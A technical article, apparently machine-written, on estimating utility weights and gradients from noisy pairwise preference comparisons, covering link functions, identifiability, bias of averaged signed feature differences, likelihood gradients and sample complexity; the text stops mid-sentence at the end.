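# Gradient estimators from noisy pairwise preferences: bias, proportionality and convergence

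## Comparison feedback and what it can reveal about utility

Pairwise comparison measures preferences by having a person choose the better of two options. Market researchers use it in surveys, search companies use it to compare rankings of results, and developers of large language models use it to find out which of two answers people prefer. *Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem* (Yue and Joachims, 2009) gives the usual reason for the method. It is unclear how to derive a reliable score, such as 5.6, from a user's behaviour towards a page of search results, but experiments can reliably show which of two pages the user prefers.

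However, each comparison returns only one bit, and that bit is noisy because people answer inconsistently. Many algorithms use these bits to estimate a utility function, which gives every option a number for how good it is, or that function's gradient, the direction in which utility rises fastest. Some of these estimates equal the true quantity on average, others equal a positive multiple of it, and some point the wrong way. Before sorting the estimates into these groups, we need to know what an unlimited number of answers could reveal about utility.

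### The comparison model

Describe each option a by a list of numbers, its features φ(a), and suppose that its utility is a weighted sum of them, u(a) = θ*·φ(a). The weight vector θ* is the true parameter. When a judge compares a with b, only the feature difference x = φ(a) − φ(b) matters, and the utility gap between the two options is θ*·x. Write y = +1 if the first option wins and y = −1 if the second does. The model is then

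P(y = +1) = σ(θ*·x/τ).

The link σ is an increasing function that turns a utility gap into a win probability. It satisfies σ(−t) = 1 − σ(t), so options with equal utility each win half the time, and swapping two options swaps their win probabilities. The temperature τ is the scale of the noise. At a higher τ, the utility gap must be larger for a judge's answers to be reliable. We use τ = 1 unless stated otherwise.

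The linear form can also accommodate curved utilities, because the features may be any fixed functions of the options. For example, Li and Xu (2026), in *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model*, approximate a curved utility of a single quantity with straight segments, each with its own feature.

### Where the link comes from

The link need not be an arbitrary choice of curve. Suppose that at the moment of judgement the person perceives the utility of a as u(a) + ε_a and that of b as u(b) + ε_b, where the two errors are independent draws from one distribution, and picks whichever looks larger. The first option wins when

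ε_b − ε_a < u(a) − u(b) = θ*·x.

The probability of that event is F(θ*·x), where F is the distribution function of the noise difference ε_b − ε_a. The link is therefore F, with the temperature as its scale. The symmetry needs no further assumption, because exchanging two independent draws from one distribution leaves the distribution of their difference unchanged. *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) sets up the problem in this general form and treats the two standard models as special cases.

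The first of these gives the Bradley-Terry model. The errors follow a Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell curve that arises as a limiting distribution of maxima) with scale τ, so their difference has a logistic distribution with the same scale, and the link is σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). In the second, which goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, the errors are normal with standard deviation s. Their difference is then normal with standard deviation s√2, which is the temperature, and the link is the standard normal distribution function.

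The table gives the probability that the better option wins under both links. The normal link has a temperature of 1.596, which makes the two curves equally steep at a gap of zero. The second column is for a noiseless judge.

| Utility gap | No noise | Logistic, τ = 1 | Normal, τ = 1.596 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.525 | 0.525 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.731 | 0.735 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.982 | 0.994 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.99995 | 0.9999999998 |

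The two links are nearly identical for close contests but differ for lopsided ones. At a gap of 4, the weaker option wins about 18 times in a thousand under the logistic link and 6 times under the normal one. A data set of close contests will therefore rarely show which link is right. The section on likelihood gradients covers the consequences of using the wrong one.

### Location, scale and direction

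Econometricians call a parameter identified if one could deduce it from the exact distribution of the data. The lecture notes *Identification in Econometrics* explain that identification comes before estimation because, if two parameter values imply the same distribution, no estimator can converge to the right one.

Comparisons do not reveal the level of utility, because adding a constant k to every option's utility leaves the gap unchanged: (u(a) + k) − (u(b) + k) = u(a) − u(b). They do not reveal its scale either. Multiplying θ* and τ by the same positive number leaves the ratio θ*·x/τ unchanged, and therefore every win probability. For example, a judge who cares twice as much about everything and is twice as noisy gives each answer with the same probability as before. Bunch (1991), in *Estimability in the Multinomial Probit Model*, started from these same two facts about choice data.

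A known link yields the ratio θ*/τ. To go further, an analyst has to fix the scale by convention, and that choice reveals nothing about the judge. The usual conventions, listed in the lecture notes, are to give the parameter vector length 1, set one of its components to 1, or set the noise scale to 1. Ge and colleagues instead make the weights non-negative and let them sum to 1.

Even θ*/τ cannot be identified if the pairs do not vary enough. If two parameters θ and θ′ give the same win probability for a pair with feature difference x, then (θ − θ′)·x = 0, because σ is strictly increasing. Parameters that agree on every pair can therefore differ only in directions orthogonal to all the feature differences, so identifying θ*/τ requires the feature differences to span the whole space. *Learning Mixtures of Random Utility Models with Features from Incomplete Preferences* (2020) proves that this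 rank condition is necessary and sufficient for full rankings as well as for pairs.

Li and Xu give an example in which the condition holds although the comparisons look disconnected. Four options have features (0,0), (1,1), (0,1) and (1,0). The judge compares the first with the second and the third with the fourth, but never compares options across the two pairs. The first comparison reveals θ₁ + θ₂ and the second reveals θ₁ − θ₂. Because the pairs share features, these two values determine both weights, and therefore every comparison the judge didn't make. *ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on learning utility functions for language-model answers, notes that in practice utilities are comparable only between items or features that similar training comparisons connect. If judges compare poems only with other poems, their comparisons may not determine how poems rank against everything else.

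If the link is unknown, comparisons can identify at most the direction of θ*, because replacing σ(t) by σ(t/k) and θ* by kθ* changes no probability. *Identification in Econometrics* shows that mean-zero noise is not enough to identify even the direction if the noise's shape may differ from pair to pair. For any rival parameter, one can build noise that reproduces each observed win probability, then place the remaining probability mass far enough out to make the mean zero. If the noise instead has median zero, the first option wins at least half the time exactly when θ*·x ≥ 0, so the win probabilities determine the sign of every gap. These signs determine the direction of θ* if the feature differences span the space and one feature with a non-zero weight ranges over the whole real line whatever the values of the others.

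When features take only a few values, comparisons may leave many directions of θ* possible. Take θ* = (3, 1) and suppose that the only feature differences in the data are (1,0), (0,1) and (1,−1). All three utility gaps are positive, so θ₁ > θ₂ > 0, which leaves a wedge of directions 45 degrees wide. If the same unknown link applies to all three pairs, the order of the win probabilities also implies that θ₁ > 2θ₂, and the wedge narrows to about 27 degrees. More answers to the same three questions will not narrow it further. Khan, Komarova and Nekipelov (2026) show in *Random Set Quantile Estimation of Partially Identified Discrete Response Models* that estimation in this setting can also fail, because the classical maximum score estimator, which looks for the weights that correctly predict the most answers, may not converge to the set of admissible directions and may instead land at random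 in one of several regions around it.

Even when maximum score works, it converges slowly. According to *Maximum Score Estimation of Preference Parameters for a Binary Choice Model* (2013), its error shrinks with the cube root of the sample size, so halving the error takes eight times the data, compared with four times for an ordinary average. It also determines only whether a win probability is above or below one half. Stoker (1984), in *Consistent Estimation of Scaled Coefficients*, used the distribution of the features to estimate coefficients up to scale under an unknown link, and the next section takes this approach.

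### Why the judge's mistakes carry the magnitude

It seems natural to treat noise purely as a nuisance. For magnitudes this is backwards. A judge without noise picks the better option every time at a gap of 0.1 and every time at a gap of 10, so the two records are identical. A Bradley-Terry judge at temperature 1 picks the better option 52.5% of the time in the first case and 99.995% in the second, and one can solve for the gap from the win probability p:

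θ*·x = τ log(p/(1 − p)).

*Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery* (2020) uses the frequency of choice errors to measure how strongly people prefer one thing to another, because errors become rarer as the utility gap between the two grows.

Ge and colleagues prove that noise can make comparisons more informative about utility. Suppose the feature weights θ* are non-negative and one option in every pair beats the other on every feature. A noiseless judge always chooses the dominant option, whatever the weights, so the data contain no information about them. Under Bradley-Terry noise, the same pairs are informative because each win probability gives one linear equation in θ*.

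*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) reaches the same conclusion for stretches of behaviour, where utility is the sum of rewards along the way. Logistic comparisons with a known temperature determine the reward of every possible step. Noiseless comparisons never determine the reward's scale, and in some environments they determine only an ordering. The paper adds that its result for noisy comparisons depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on infinite data. Mistakes therefore reveal the size of a utility gap only when combined with an assumption about how mistakes arise. For example, the figure of 52.5% implies a gap of 0.1 only under an assumed link between utility gaps and choice probabilities. Without that link, it shows only that the gap is smaller than the one behind 99.995%.

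Comparisons also reveal little about the gap when there is too little noise or too much. At a gap of 10 times the temperature, the weaker option wins about once in 22,000 comparisons, and until it has won once, the data put no finite upper limit on the gap. As the temperature rises without limit, every probability approaches one half. For the logistic link with known τ, one answer carries Fisher information p(1 − p)/τ² about the gap. The inverse of this number, divided by the number of answers, is the smallest variance an unbiased estimate can have. If the gap is fixed and the temperature varies, the information peaks when the gap is about 2.4 times the temperature, where the weaker option wins roughly 8% of the time.

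### Five properties that are easy to confuse

Papers on comparison feedback make different claims about their estimators, often in similar words. Let g be an estimate computed from the answers, and let v ≠ 0 be its target, such as θ* or a gradient.

- Unbiased: E[g] = v.
- Proportional: E[g] = c·v, for a scaling constant c > 0.
- Positively correlated with the target: E[g]·v > 0.
- Zero on average at the truth: E[g(θ)] = 0 when θ = θ*, where g(θ) is computed at a trial value θ.
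- Consistent: the estimate from n answers converges in probability to θ* as n grows.

An unbiased estimate is also proportional, with c = 1, and a proportional estimate is also positively correlated with the target, but neither converse holds. For example, suppose half of the comparisons have x = (1,0) and half have x = (0,1), with a logistic link and θ* = (4,1), and the estimate is g = y·x, the feature difference with the sign of the outcome. Its expected value is about (0.48, 0.23), which has a positive inner product with θ*, so g is positively correlated with the target. But g is not proportional, because its first expected component is only about twice the second, while θ* has a ratio of four. The ratio shrinks because the link compresses the large utility gap more than the small one. The next section proves that this distortion cancels for certain distributions of x.

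The fourth property applies to a different kind of object, an estimating function. For the logistic link, an example is g(θ) = (w − σ(θ·x))·x, where w is 1 if the first option won and 0 otherwise. If θ = θ*, the bracket is w minus the probability that w = 1, so it averages to zero for every x. The maximum-likelihood estimate is the θ at which these terms sum to zero over the data. This does not make the estimate unbiased, and Li and Xu derive an explicit term for its bias in finite samples.

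Suppose a single comparison with x = 1 and θ* = 1 is repeated ten times. The maximum-likelihood estimate is log(p̂/(1 − p̂)), where p̂ is the observed share of wins for the first option. With probability 0.731¹⁰, about 4.4%, the first option wins all ten times and the estimate is infinite, so the estimator has no finite mean. It is still consistent, because p̂ converges to 0.731 as the number of repetitions grows. The fourth property does not guarantee consistency by itself, since a function that averages to zero at every θ also has it but can't be used to find θ*.

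Yue and Joachims prove that their estimate is unbiased for the gradient of a smoothed function, which averages the win probability over a small ball around each point. This is a different quantity from the gradient of utility at the point itself.

### Climbing with noisy estimates

Most of the algorithms in question use their estimates for stochastic gradient ascent. The method starts somewhere, computes a noisy estimate g of the uphill direction, takes a step, and repeats:

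θ_new = θ_old + η·g.

The step size η is usually small or shrinks over time, so that the errors of many steps largely cancel while the average direction accumulates. The moving point may be an estimate of the judge's parameter θ*, in which case the algorithm climbs the likelihood of the recorded answers. It may instead be an option, such as the settings of a search engine, in which case the algorithm climbs the judge's utility without needing to estimate θ*.

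This explains why proportionality is often enough. If E[g] = c·v, the average step is ηc·v, so the unknown constant c only rescales the step size η, which someone has to choose anyway. Positive correlation also helps, because a small enough step still leads uphill on average, though not by the shortest path. But positive correlation is not enough to measure θ*, as the example with weights 4 and 1 showed. In that example, averaging more answers only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong ratio.

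### Fixed and chosen comparisons

In some studies the pairs are chosen before any answers are collected. Li and Xu analyse a questionnaire whose questions the experimenter fixes in advance, and Ge and colleagues call the setting passive when pairs are drawn at random from a distribution. The analyst must then work with whatever feature differences the data contain, including those from the uninformative dominated pairs described above.

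An algorithm that picks its own pairs can do much better. In the noiseless case, Ge and colleagues effectively run a binary search in which each question cuts the set of possible weight vectors roughly in half along one dimension. The number of questions grows only slightly faster than the number of features. This determines the relative weights even though the judge never errs, because the algorithm can construct pairs that trade one feature against another ever more finely. The answers don't determine the overall scale, so Ge and colleagues set it by requiring the weights to sum to 1. With noise, the algorithm repeats each question and takes the majority answer. For close calls under the logistic link, a utility gap ten times smaller requires about a hundred times as many repetitions.

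Yue and Joachims choose pairs to find points of higher utility. Their algorithm compares the current point with a neighbour in a random direction at a distance δ, the perturbation radius. If the neighbour is preferred, the algorithm moves the current point towards it. Otherwise, the point stays where it is.

The survey *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018) notes that the share of wins may become biased when an algorithm chooses pairs based on earlier answers, because the number of times a pair is compared then depends on its earlier results. Suppose that two options are equally good and that an algorithm asks about them once, stops if the first one wins, and asks once more if it loses. The recorded share of wins for the first option is 1 with probability 1/2, 1/2 with probability 1/4 and 0 with probability 1/4. Its average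 is 0.625, although the true win probability is 0.5. Each answer still follows the model, given the pair and everything that came before it. Yue and Joachims therefore require only that their gradient estimate have the right expected value given the current point, which remains true when pairs are chosen based on earlier answers.

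## Averaging signed feature differences

The simplest estimate of a judge's weights is the average of y·x over all comparisons. The product y·x is always the winner's features minus the loser's, because y flips the sign of x when the second option wins. The average therefore measures how much winners exceed losers on each feature. Computing it requires no link function, temperature or optimisation.

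Swapping the two options in a pair flips the signs of x and y, so y·x does not change. We can therefore assume that a coin toss decides which option comes first. Then x and −x are equally likely, so x has mean zero and covariance matrix S = E[xxᵀ].

To find the expected value of the estimate, hold the pair fixed and average over the judge's noise. The outcome is +1 with probability σ(θ*·x) and −1 otherwise, so its mean is s(θ*·x), where s(t) = 2σ(t) − 1. Averaging over pairs gives

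E[yx] = E[s(θ*·x)·x].

If s were a straight line through the origin, s(t) = kt, the right-hand side would equal k·S·θ* whatever the distribution of x. But s levels off at −1 and +1, so lopsided pairs count for less than their utility gaps would warrant. In the earlier example with weights 4 and 1, this compressed a ratio of four to about two. For some distributions of x, however, the levelling-off changes only the overall length of the result:

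E[yx] = c·S·θ*, with c > 0.

### Proof by symmetry

Suppose that rotating x does not change its distribution, so that no direction in feature space is special. Let u be the unit vector that points along θ*, and split x into a part along u and a remainder r perpendicular to it:

x = (u·x)u + r.

Now replace r by −r. The utility gap θ*·x stays the same, and so does the judge's win probability. By symmetry, the two versions of x are equally likely. Their contributions to the average, s(θ*·x)·r and −s(θ*·x)·r, cancel, which leaves

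E[yx] = E[s(θ*·x)(u·x)]·u.

The factor in front of u is positive because s(t) has the same sign as t, so the average points along θ*. Here S is a multiple of the identity matrix, so Sθ* points the same way and the formula above holds. The proof assumes only that the link is increasing and symmetric, and it also works for a noiseless judge.

### Proof for Gaussian features

Real features have different variances and are correlated, so rotational symmetry is a lot to ask. If x is Gaussian with any covariance S, Stein's lemma gives the result along with an explicit constant. In one dimension, the standard normal density φ satisfies φ′(z) = −zφ(z), and integration by parts turns this into E[z·h(z)] = E[h′(z)] for any smooth function h that does not grow too fast. The version for several dimensions is

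E[h(x)·x] = S·E[∇h(x)].

Set h(x) = s(θ*·x). By the chain rule its gradient is 2σ′(θ*·x)·θ*, so

E[yx] = 2E[σ′(θ*·x)]·S·θ*.

The constant c = 2E[σ′(θ*·x)] is twice the average slope of the link at the utility gaps in the data. The standard links are steepest at a gap of zero, so c is large when most utility gaps are small relative to the noise.

*Functional linear and single-index models* (2022) uses an infinite-dimensional version of the same identity for data in which each observation's features form a curve. Ordinary least squares again finds the right direction without information about the link function. The paper calls this result rather surprising and its justification elementary.

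### The general condition

Both proofs are special cases of a third. Write t = θ*·x for the utility gap, and suppose that the average of x among pairs with the same gap is a linear function of that gap:

E[x | t] = a·t, for some fixed vector a.

Multiplying both sides by t and averaging gives Sθ* = a·E[t²], which determines a. The expected outcome depends on x only through t, so one can average over x within each value of t first:

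E[yx] = E[s(t)·E[x | t]] = a·E[s(t)t] = (E[s(t)t]/E[t²])·S·θ*.

The constant is therefore c = E[s(t)t]/E[t²]. It is positive because s(t)t is never negative.

The result comes from regression analysis. Duan and Li (1991), in *A Bias Bound for Least Squares Linear Regression*, credit David Brillinger with showing in 1977 and 1982 that least squares finds the right direction for Gaussian regressors even when the link is nonlinear and unknown. They state the theorem under the weaker linear-conditional-mean condition above. *Merging Two Cultures* (2021) also derives Brillinger's constant from the covariance between the expected outcome and the weighted sum of features. Li and Duan (1989), in *Regression Analysis Under Link Violation*, treat likelihood fits, which the next section covers.

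In general regression the covariance can be zero. If the expected outcome were t² and t were symmetric around zero, the average of s(t)t would be zero and least squares would miss the relationship. *Least squares estimation in the monotone single index model* (2016) points out that this cannot happen when the link is monotone and not constant, as every comparison link is. It also proves that the error of the linear estimator then shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size. This is faster than the cube root rate of the maximum score estimator, which does not need the same assumption about the features.

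The condition only needs to hold for the direction of θ*. *L1-Regularized Least Squares for Support Recovery of High Dimensional Single Index Models* (2015) states it this way and adds a penalty on the size of the weights to identify the few features, out of many, that matter. Since the direction of θ* is unknown beforehand, in practice one wants a distribution that satisfies the condition in every direction. Elliptical distributions, whose densities are constant on ellipsoids, do this. They include the Gaussian and heavier-tailed distributions such as the multivariate t. If the options' features are independent draws from one elliptical distribution, the feature differences are also elliptical.

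### Dividing out the covariance

The average of y·x estimates Sθ*, not θ*, and the two can point in quite different directions. Suppose that a shopper gives quality a weight of 2 and price a weight of −1. Among the pairs of products on offer, the differences in quality and price are Gaussian with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8, since better products cost more. Then

Sθ* = (2 − 0.8, 1.6 − 1) = (1.2, 0.6).

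On average, the products the shopper picks are more expensive than the ones they reject, even though the shopper prefers lower prices. Someone who read the average as a set of weights would conclude that the shopper likes high prices. The vector (1.2, 0.6) lies 53 degrees from θ*, and multiplying it by S⁻¹ recovers (2, −1).

Units cause a similar problem. Recording prices in cents instead of dollars makes every price difference a hundred times larger and the corresponding weight a hundred times smaller, but it makes the price component of the average a hundred times larger. Dividing by S corrects for this.

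With sample averages in place of expected values, multiplying by S⁻¹ gives

(sum of x·xᵀ)⁻¹ · (sum of y·x),

which is the ordinary least-squares regression of y on x without an intercept. A standard regression program therefore computes the corrected estimate, even though y takes only the values +1 and −1. One can also rescale the features first. *Linear regression estimation in non-linear single index models* (2016) centres them and multiplies them by the inverse square root of their estimated covariance, which makes them uncorrelated with unit variance. The weight vector in the rescaled coordinates is S^(1/2)θ*, so a second multiplication by S^(−1/2) is needed to return to θ*.

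The correction is unnecessary if the goal is only to improve an option. The inner product of θ* with Sθ* is the variance of the utility gap, which is positive. The raw average therefore has a positive inner product with θ*, and a small step along it raises utility. In the shopper's case, such a step would raise both quality and price, and utility would rise by 2 × 1.2 − 0.6 = 1.8 units per unit of step. A step of the same length along θ* would raise utility by about two-thirds more.

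### Bounds on the constant

Since c = E[s(t)t]/E[t²], one can rewrite it as a weighted average of the ratio s(t)/t with weights proportional to t². This ratio is the slope of the straight line from the origin to the curve s at t. For the logistic and normal links, s is concave for t above 0, so the slope falls as the gap grows. It starts at s′(0) = 2σ′(0) for tiny gaps. If no gap in the data exceeds B in size, the slope never falls below s(B)/B. Therefore

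s(B)/B ≤ c ≤ 2σ′(0).

For the logistic link, s(t) = tanh(t/2) and 2σ′(0) = 0.5. The constant c lies between 0.381 and 0.5 if the gaps are at most 2, and between 0.197 and 0.5 if they are at most 5. So an analyst who can bound the gaps knows c to within a factor of 1.3 in the first case and 2.5 in the second, without knowing θ* or the exact distribution of x. At a temperature τ other than 1, the same bounds hold with θ*/τ in place of θ*.

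Gaussian features have no largest gap, so the lower bound does not apply to them. With the normal link and S equal to the identity, however, the constant has an exact formula. The slope of the link is then the normal density φ, and θ*·x is normal with standard deviation ‖θ*‖, the length of the weight vector. Averaging one bell curve over another gives

c = √(2/π)/√(1 + ‖θ*‖²).

This equals 0.564 when ‖θ*‖ = 1 and 0.252 when ‖θ*‖ = 3, so the average is not a linear function of the weights. Tripling all of a judge's weights, from ‖θ*‖ = 1 to ‖θ*‖ = 3, makes the average only 1.34 times as long.

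### Recovering the length of the weight vector

If the link and the temperature are known, the formula also works in reverse. Under the normal link with S equal to the identity, the length of E[yx] is

m = c‖θ*‖ = √(2/π)·‖θ*‖/√(1 + ‖θ*‖²).

Let q = m/√(2/π). Solving for the norm gives ‖θ*‖ = q/√(1 − q²). But as ‖θ*‖ grows, m quickly approaches its upper limit of √(2/π) ≈ 0.798, the value for a noiseless judge. The table shows the effect of a 0.01 error in an analyst's estimate of m.

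| True ‖θ*‖ | c | True m | Norm inferred if m is 0.01 too low | Norm inferred if m is 0.01 too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.564 | 0.564 | 0.97 | 1.04 |
| 3 | 0.252 | 0.757 | 2.66 | 3.49 |
| 10 | 0.079 | 0.794 | 5.28 | no solution |

A small error in m produces an error in the norm about √(π/2)·(1 + ‖θ*‖²)^(3/2) times as large. This factor is about 3.5 at norm 1, 40 at norm 3 and 1,270 at norm 10. At norm 3, reducing the standard error of m to 0.01 takes about 4,300 independent comparisons. The factor grows with the norm because the information about the norm comes from the judge's mistakes, and a judge with a very long weight vector makes almost none.

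Wu (1996), in *The Quasi-Likelihood Estimation in Regression*, recovers the scale in two steps without an exact formula for c. The first step estimates only the direction of the weights, most simply by least squares. The second step treats that direction as known, which reduces each observation's features to a single number, and fits the scale using the known link. In Wu's simulations with three Gaussian features and weights of 1, 1 and 2, the estimates averaged close to the true weights at sample sizes of 50 and 100. However, each observation was a count of successes in 50 trials, which provides far more information than a single comparison, and the weight vector was not long enough to make the scale hard to estimate.

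### When the average points the wrong way

The linear-conditional-mean condition can fail for very ordinary features. Suppose that x has two independent components, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and that θ* = (2, 1) with a logistic link. The covariance is the identity, so there is nothing to divide out. The feature difference (1, 1) has a gap of 3 and an expected outcome of 0.905. For (1, −1) the gap is 1 and the expected outcome 0.462. The other two differences are the negatives of these and contribute the same values of y·x. The average is

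E[yx] = ((0.905 + 0.462)/2, (0.905 − 0.462)/2) = (0.684, 0.222).

The ratio of the components is about 3.1 instead of 2, and the vector is about 8.6 degrees off. The proof requires each feature's average to be proportional to the gap, but the second feature's average is 1 among pairs with a gap of 3 and −1 among pairs with a gap of 1.

Without noise, both gaps give an outcome of +1, and the average is (1, 0). The second feature disappears because the first alone determines every comparison, and the error grows to 26.6 degrees. More noise makes each answer less informative but also makes the linear estimate less biased. At a temperature of 10, the utility gaps fall on the nearly straight middle part of s, and the error is only about 0.1 degrees.

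In this example the signs are still right, or at worst zero. That holds whenever the components of x are independent and symmetric around zero, because raising one of them always moves the expected outcome in the direction of its weight. With dependent features even the signs can be wrong after the covariance correction. Keep θ* = (2, 1) and the logistic link, and suppose that the feature differences are ±(3, 1) and ±(1, −1), all equally likely. The gaps are 7 and 1, and the expected outcomes 0.998 and 0.462. Least squares fits both exactly by solving

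3b₁ + b₂ = 0.998 and b₁ − b₂ = 0.462,

which gives b = (0.365, −0.097). The judge likes the second feature, and the estimate has it as a defect. The larger gap is seven times the smaller one, but its expected outcome is only about twice as large. A linear fit can reproduce that only with a negative second weight.

Duan and Li derived a limit on how bad such errors can get. Their bound depends on two quantities. The first, ν², measures how far the features depart from the linear-conditional-mean condition. For any weighted combination of features, regress it on the utility gap with a straight line and then with the best curve, and take the share of its variance that the curve explains and the line does not. The largest such share over all combinations is ν². The second quantity, R², is the usual share of the outcome's variance that the linear regression on x explains. The angle between the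 least-squares weights and θ*, taken after rescaling the features to be uncorrelated with unit variance, satisfies

sin²(angle) ≤ ν²(1 − R²)/(R²(1 − ν²)),

as long as the right-hand side is below 1. If it is above 1, the bound is empty. When ν² = 0 the angle is zero, which is the theorem proved above.

They work through the case of x uniform on a square. The condition then holds exactly for weights in the ratios 1 to 0 and 1 to 1, and fails most badly at 1 to ⅓, where ν² = 2/27. The largest possible angles for those weights are:

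| R² | Any link | Increasing link |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 58.1° | 12.5° |
| 0.3 | 25.6° | 12.5° |
| 0.5 | 16.4° | 12.5° |
| 0.7 | 10.7° | 10.7° |
| 0.9 | 5.4° | 5.4° |

The last column is the relevant one for comparisons because every link is increasing. R² can rarely be high when outcomes are +1 and −1. With Gaussian features, it can't exceed 2/π, or about 0.64, even if the judge never errs.

The bound is tight over all links, but a typical link can give a much smaller error. On the uniform square, a noiseless judge with weights 1 and ⅓ produces an R² of 0.73 and an actual error of 5.4 degrees, compared with a bound of 9.8 degrees. Noise lowers R², which loosens the general bound, while in the example with two ±1 features it shrank the actual error towards zero. In that example, the gap determines x completely, so ν² is 1 and the bound allows every angle.

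An analyst can still use ν² as a warning sign and can compute it without any answers, because it depends only on the features and the direction of θ*. When that direction is unknown, Duan and Li suggest taking the maximum of ν² over all directions. They also show that the worst-case bias about equals ordinary sampling error when the sample size is (p − 1)(1 − ν²)/ν², where p is the number of features. For the uniform square this is 12.5, so the worst-case bias would exceed the sampling error in almost any real data set. Sampling error grows with the number of features, so the sample size at which the two are equal rises in proportion to p − 1.

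If the features have a smooth density f that falls to zero at the edge of its range, a different weighting removes the bias. Integration by parts, the step behind Stein's lemma, gives

E[−y·∇log f(x)] = 2E[σ′(θ*·x)]·θ*.

For Gaussian features, −∇log f(x) equals S⁻¹x, and the formula reduces to the one already derived. For other densities, it replaces x with a nonlinear function of x. Stoker's approach therefore requires knowing or estimating the density, which is hard with many features. Wu notes that least squares is not very robust when the linear-conditional-mean condition fails, and turns to a method of this kind by Powell and colleagues that estimates the density with a smoothing kernel. Features that take only a few values have no such density, so the method cannot be applied to the example with ±1 features.

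### Why a small constant is expensive

Even when the direction is right on average, a small c makes it hard to detect. Each term y·x is as long as x, however noisy the judge is. Noise makes these terms cancel, so their average is short compared with the terms themselves.

With d uncorrelated features of unit variance and n independent comparisons, the mean squared distance between the sample average and its expected value is (d − c²‖θ*‖²)/n, or roughly d/n. The expected value itself has length c‖θ*‖. To bring the typical error down to a fraction ε of that length, one needs about

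n = d/(ε²c²‖θ*‖²)

comparisons, which grows as 1/c². Take Gaussian features, a normal link, ten features, a weight vector of length 1 and a target error of 10%. At a temperature of 1, c is 0.564 and the analyst needs about 3,000 comparisons. At a temperature of 10, c falls to 0.079 and the number rises to about 159,000. The judge now picks the worse option in 47% of comparisons, up from 25%.

At a fixed temperature, a longer weight vector lowers c but makes the judge more reliable, so a small c does not always indicate noise. Increasing the norm from 1 to 3 lowers c from 0.564 to 0.252 but raises c‖θ*‖ from 0.564 to 0.757, so finding the direction takes fewer comparisons. However, estimating the weights to a fixed absolute precision by dividing the average by a known c takes five times as many comparisons as at norm 1.

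### Comparisons that share items

These counts assume independent comparisons, but most data sets reuse the same items. Eighty images form 3,160 pairs, and each image appears in 79 of them, so one image with unusual features affects 79 comparisons at once. In *On the Sample Complexity of Rank Regression from Pairwise Comparisons*, Kadıoğlu, Tian and colleagues (2021) work out how this reuse affects the average. They point out that two earlier analyses treated the pairs as independent, which is correct only if every item appears in a single pair.

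Their model has N items with independent Gaussian features of covariance Σ, and a judge compares M pairs drawn at random. The estimator is the average of y·Σ̂⁻¹x over the M comparisons, where Σ̂ is an estimate of Σ. To keep Σ̂ independent of the answers, they compute it from a second set of N items that the judge never sees. The inverse of the usual covariance estimate is too large on average, so they divide by N − d − 2 instead of N − 1, which makes the expected value of Σ̂⁻¹ exactly Σ⁻¹.

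Their Lemma 7 is the Gaussian result from above, in the form

E[θ̂] = c₁θ*, with c₁ = 4E[σ′(θ*·x)].

The factor is 4 instead of 2 because the difference of two independent items has covariance 2Σ, while the estimator divides only by Σ. Sharing items does not affect this result, since the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values even when the terms are dependent.

The lemma has a small flaw. The two items of a pair are drawn independently, so an item is paired with itself with probability 1/N. Then x is zero and the comparison adds nothing to the average. The proof uses 2Σ for the covariance of every difference, when the correct figure is 2Σ(1 − 1/N), and it applies Stein's lemma as if x were exactly Gaussian. Separating out the self-pairs leaves the direction unchanged but reduces c₁ by 4σ′(0)/N, which is 1/N for the logistic link, or 0.003 for a set of 300 items. Kadıoğlu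 and colleagues treat the self-pair separately later in the paper, in the part on variation between opponents.

Dependence matters for how far the estimate strays from its expected value. Apart from the error in Σ̂, the proof splits the deviation into four parts:

- the random draw picks some items more often than others;
- the answers about an item differ from their expected value given everyone's features;
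- the N available opponents are not perfectly representative of the population;
- the N items themselves are not perfectly representative either.

Kadıoğlu and colleagues bound each part separately, using the independence that remains when they fix certain variables. The first two parts shrink as M grows. The last two depend on N alone, so asking more questions about the same items doesn't reduce them.

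The resulting theorem guarantees that the estimate of c₁θ* has error at most ε with high probability if N/log²N is at least of order d/(ε²λ) and M is at least of order dN log³N/(ε²λ). Here λ is the smallest eigenvalue of Σ, the variance in the direction in which the items differ least. Because c₁θ* shrinks with c₁, keeping the same relative accuracy requires replacing ε by c₁ε. Both bounds then contain a factor of 1/c₁², consistent with the calculation for independent comparisons.

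For a fixed ε, the required number of comparisons grows only slightly faster than the number of items. But at the smallest N that the theorem allows, the bound on M is of order N² log N, which is more than the number of distinct pairs. The constants are also impractical, because one step of the proof assumes that the natural logarithm of N exceeds 18,432. The theorem therefore establishes how the error scales in the limit, but evidence for realistic sizes has to come from simulations.

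Kadıoğlu and colleagues ran these with 10, 90 and 250 Gaussian features, 300 to 30,000 items and a logistic link whose steepness they adjusted until 0%, 20% or 40% of the answers were wrong. With N log N comparisons, the angle between the estimate and θ* fell as N grew at every noise level. When they held N at 2,500 and raised M from 300 to 50,000, the error did not improve noticeably beyond about N log N (20,000) comparisons. This fits the division of the error into parts that depend on M and parts that depend only on N, and suggests that the theorem requires many more comparisons than necessary. Kadıoğlu and colleagues also think that the bound on M could be sharper.

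The number of items needed to bring the angle below 0.3 radians, about 17 degrees, rose linearly with the number of features and was inversely proportional to λ, as the theorem predicts. The dependence on λ comes from multiplying by the inverse covariance Σ̂⁻¹. If the items hardly differ in some direction, the comparisons contain little information about the weights in that direction, and the multiplication magnifies the noise there.

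## Likelihood gradients under a correct, wrong or unknown link

Averaging signed feature differences finds the right direction only for certain distributions of x. Maximum likelihood works for any distribution, but the analyst has to know the link. The reliability of maximum likelihood therefore depends on how much a slightly or badly wrong link changes the estimate.

### The gradient of one comparison

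Under the Bradley-Terry model, a trial weight vector θ gives the recorded outcome the probability σ(yθ·x), whichever option won. The log-likelihood of the comparison is log σ(yθ·x), and its negative, log(1 + e^(−yθ·x)), is the logistic loss. Since σ′ = σ(1 − σ), the derivative of log σ(s) is 1 − σ(s), which equals σ(−s). The chain rule then gives the uphill direction

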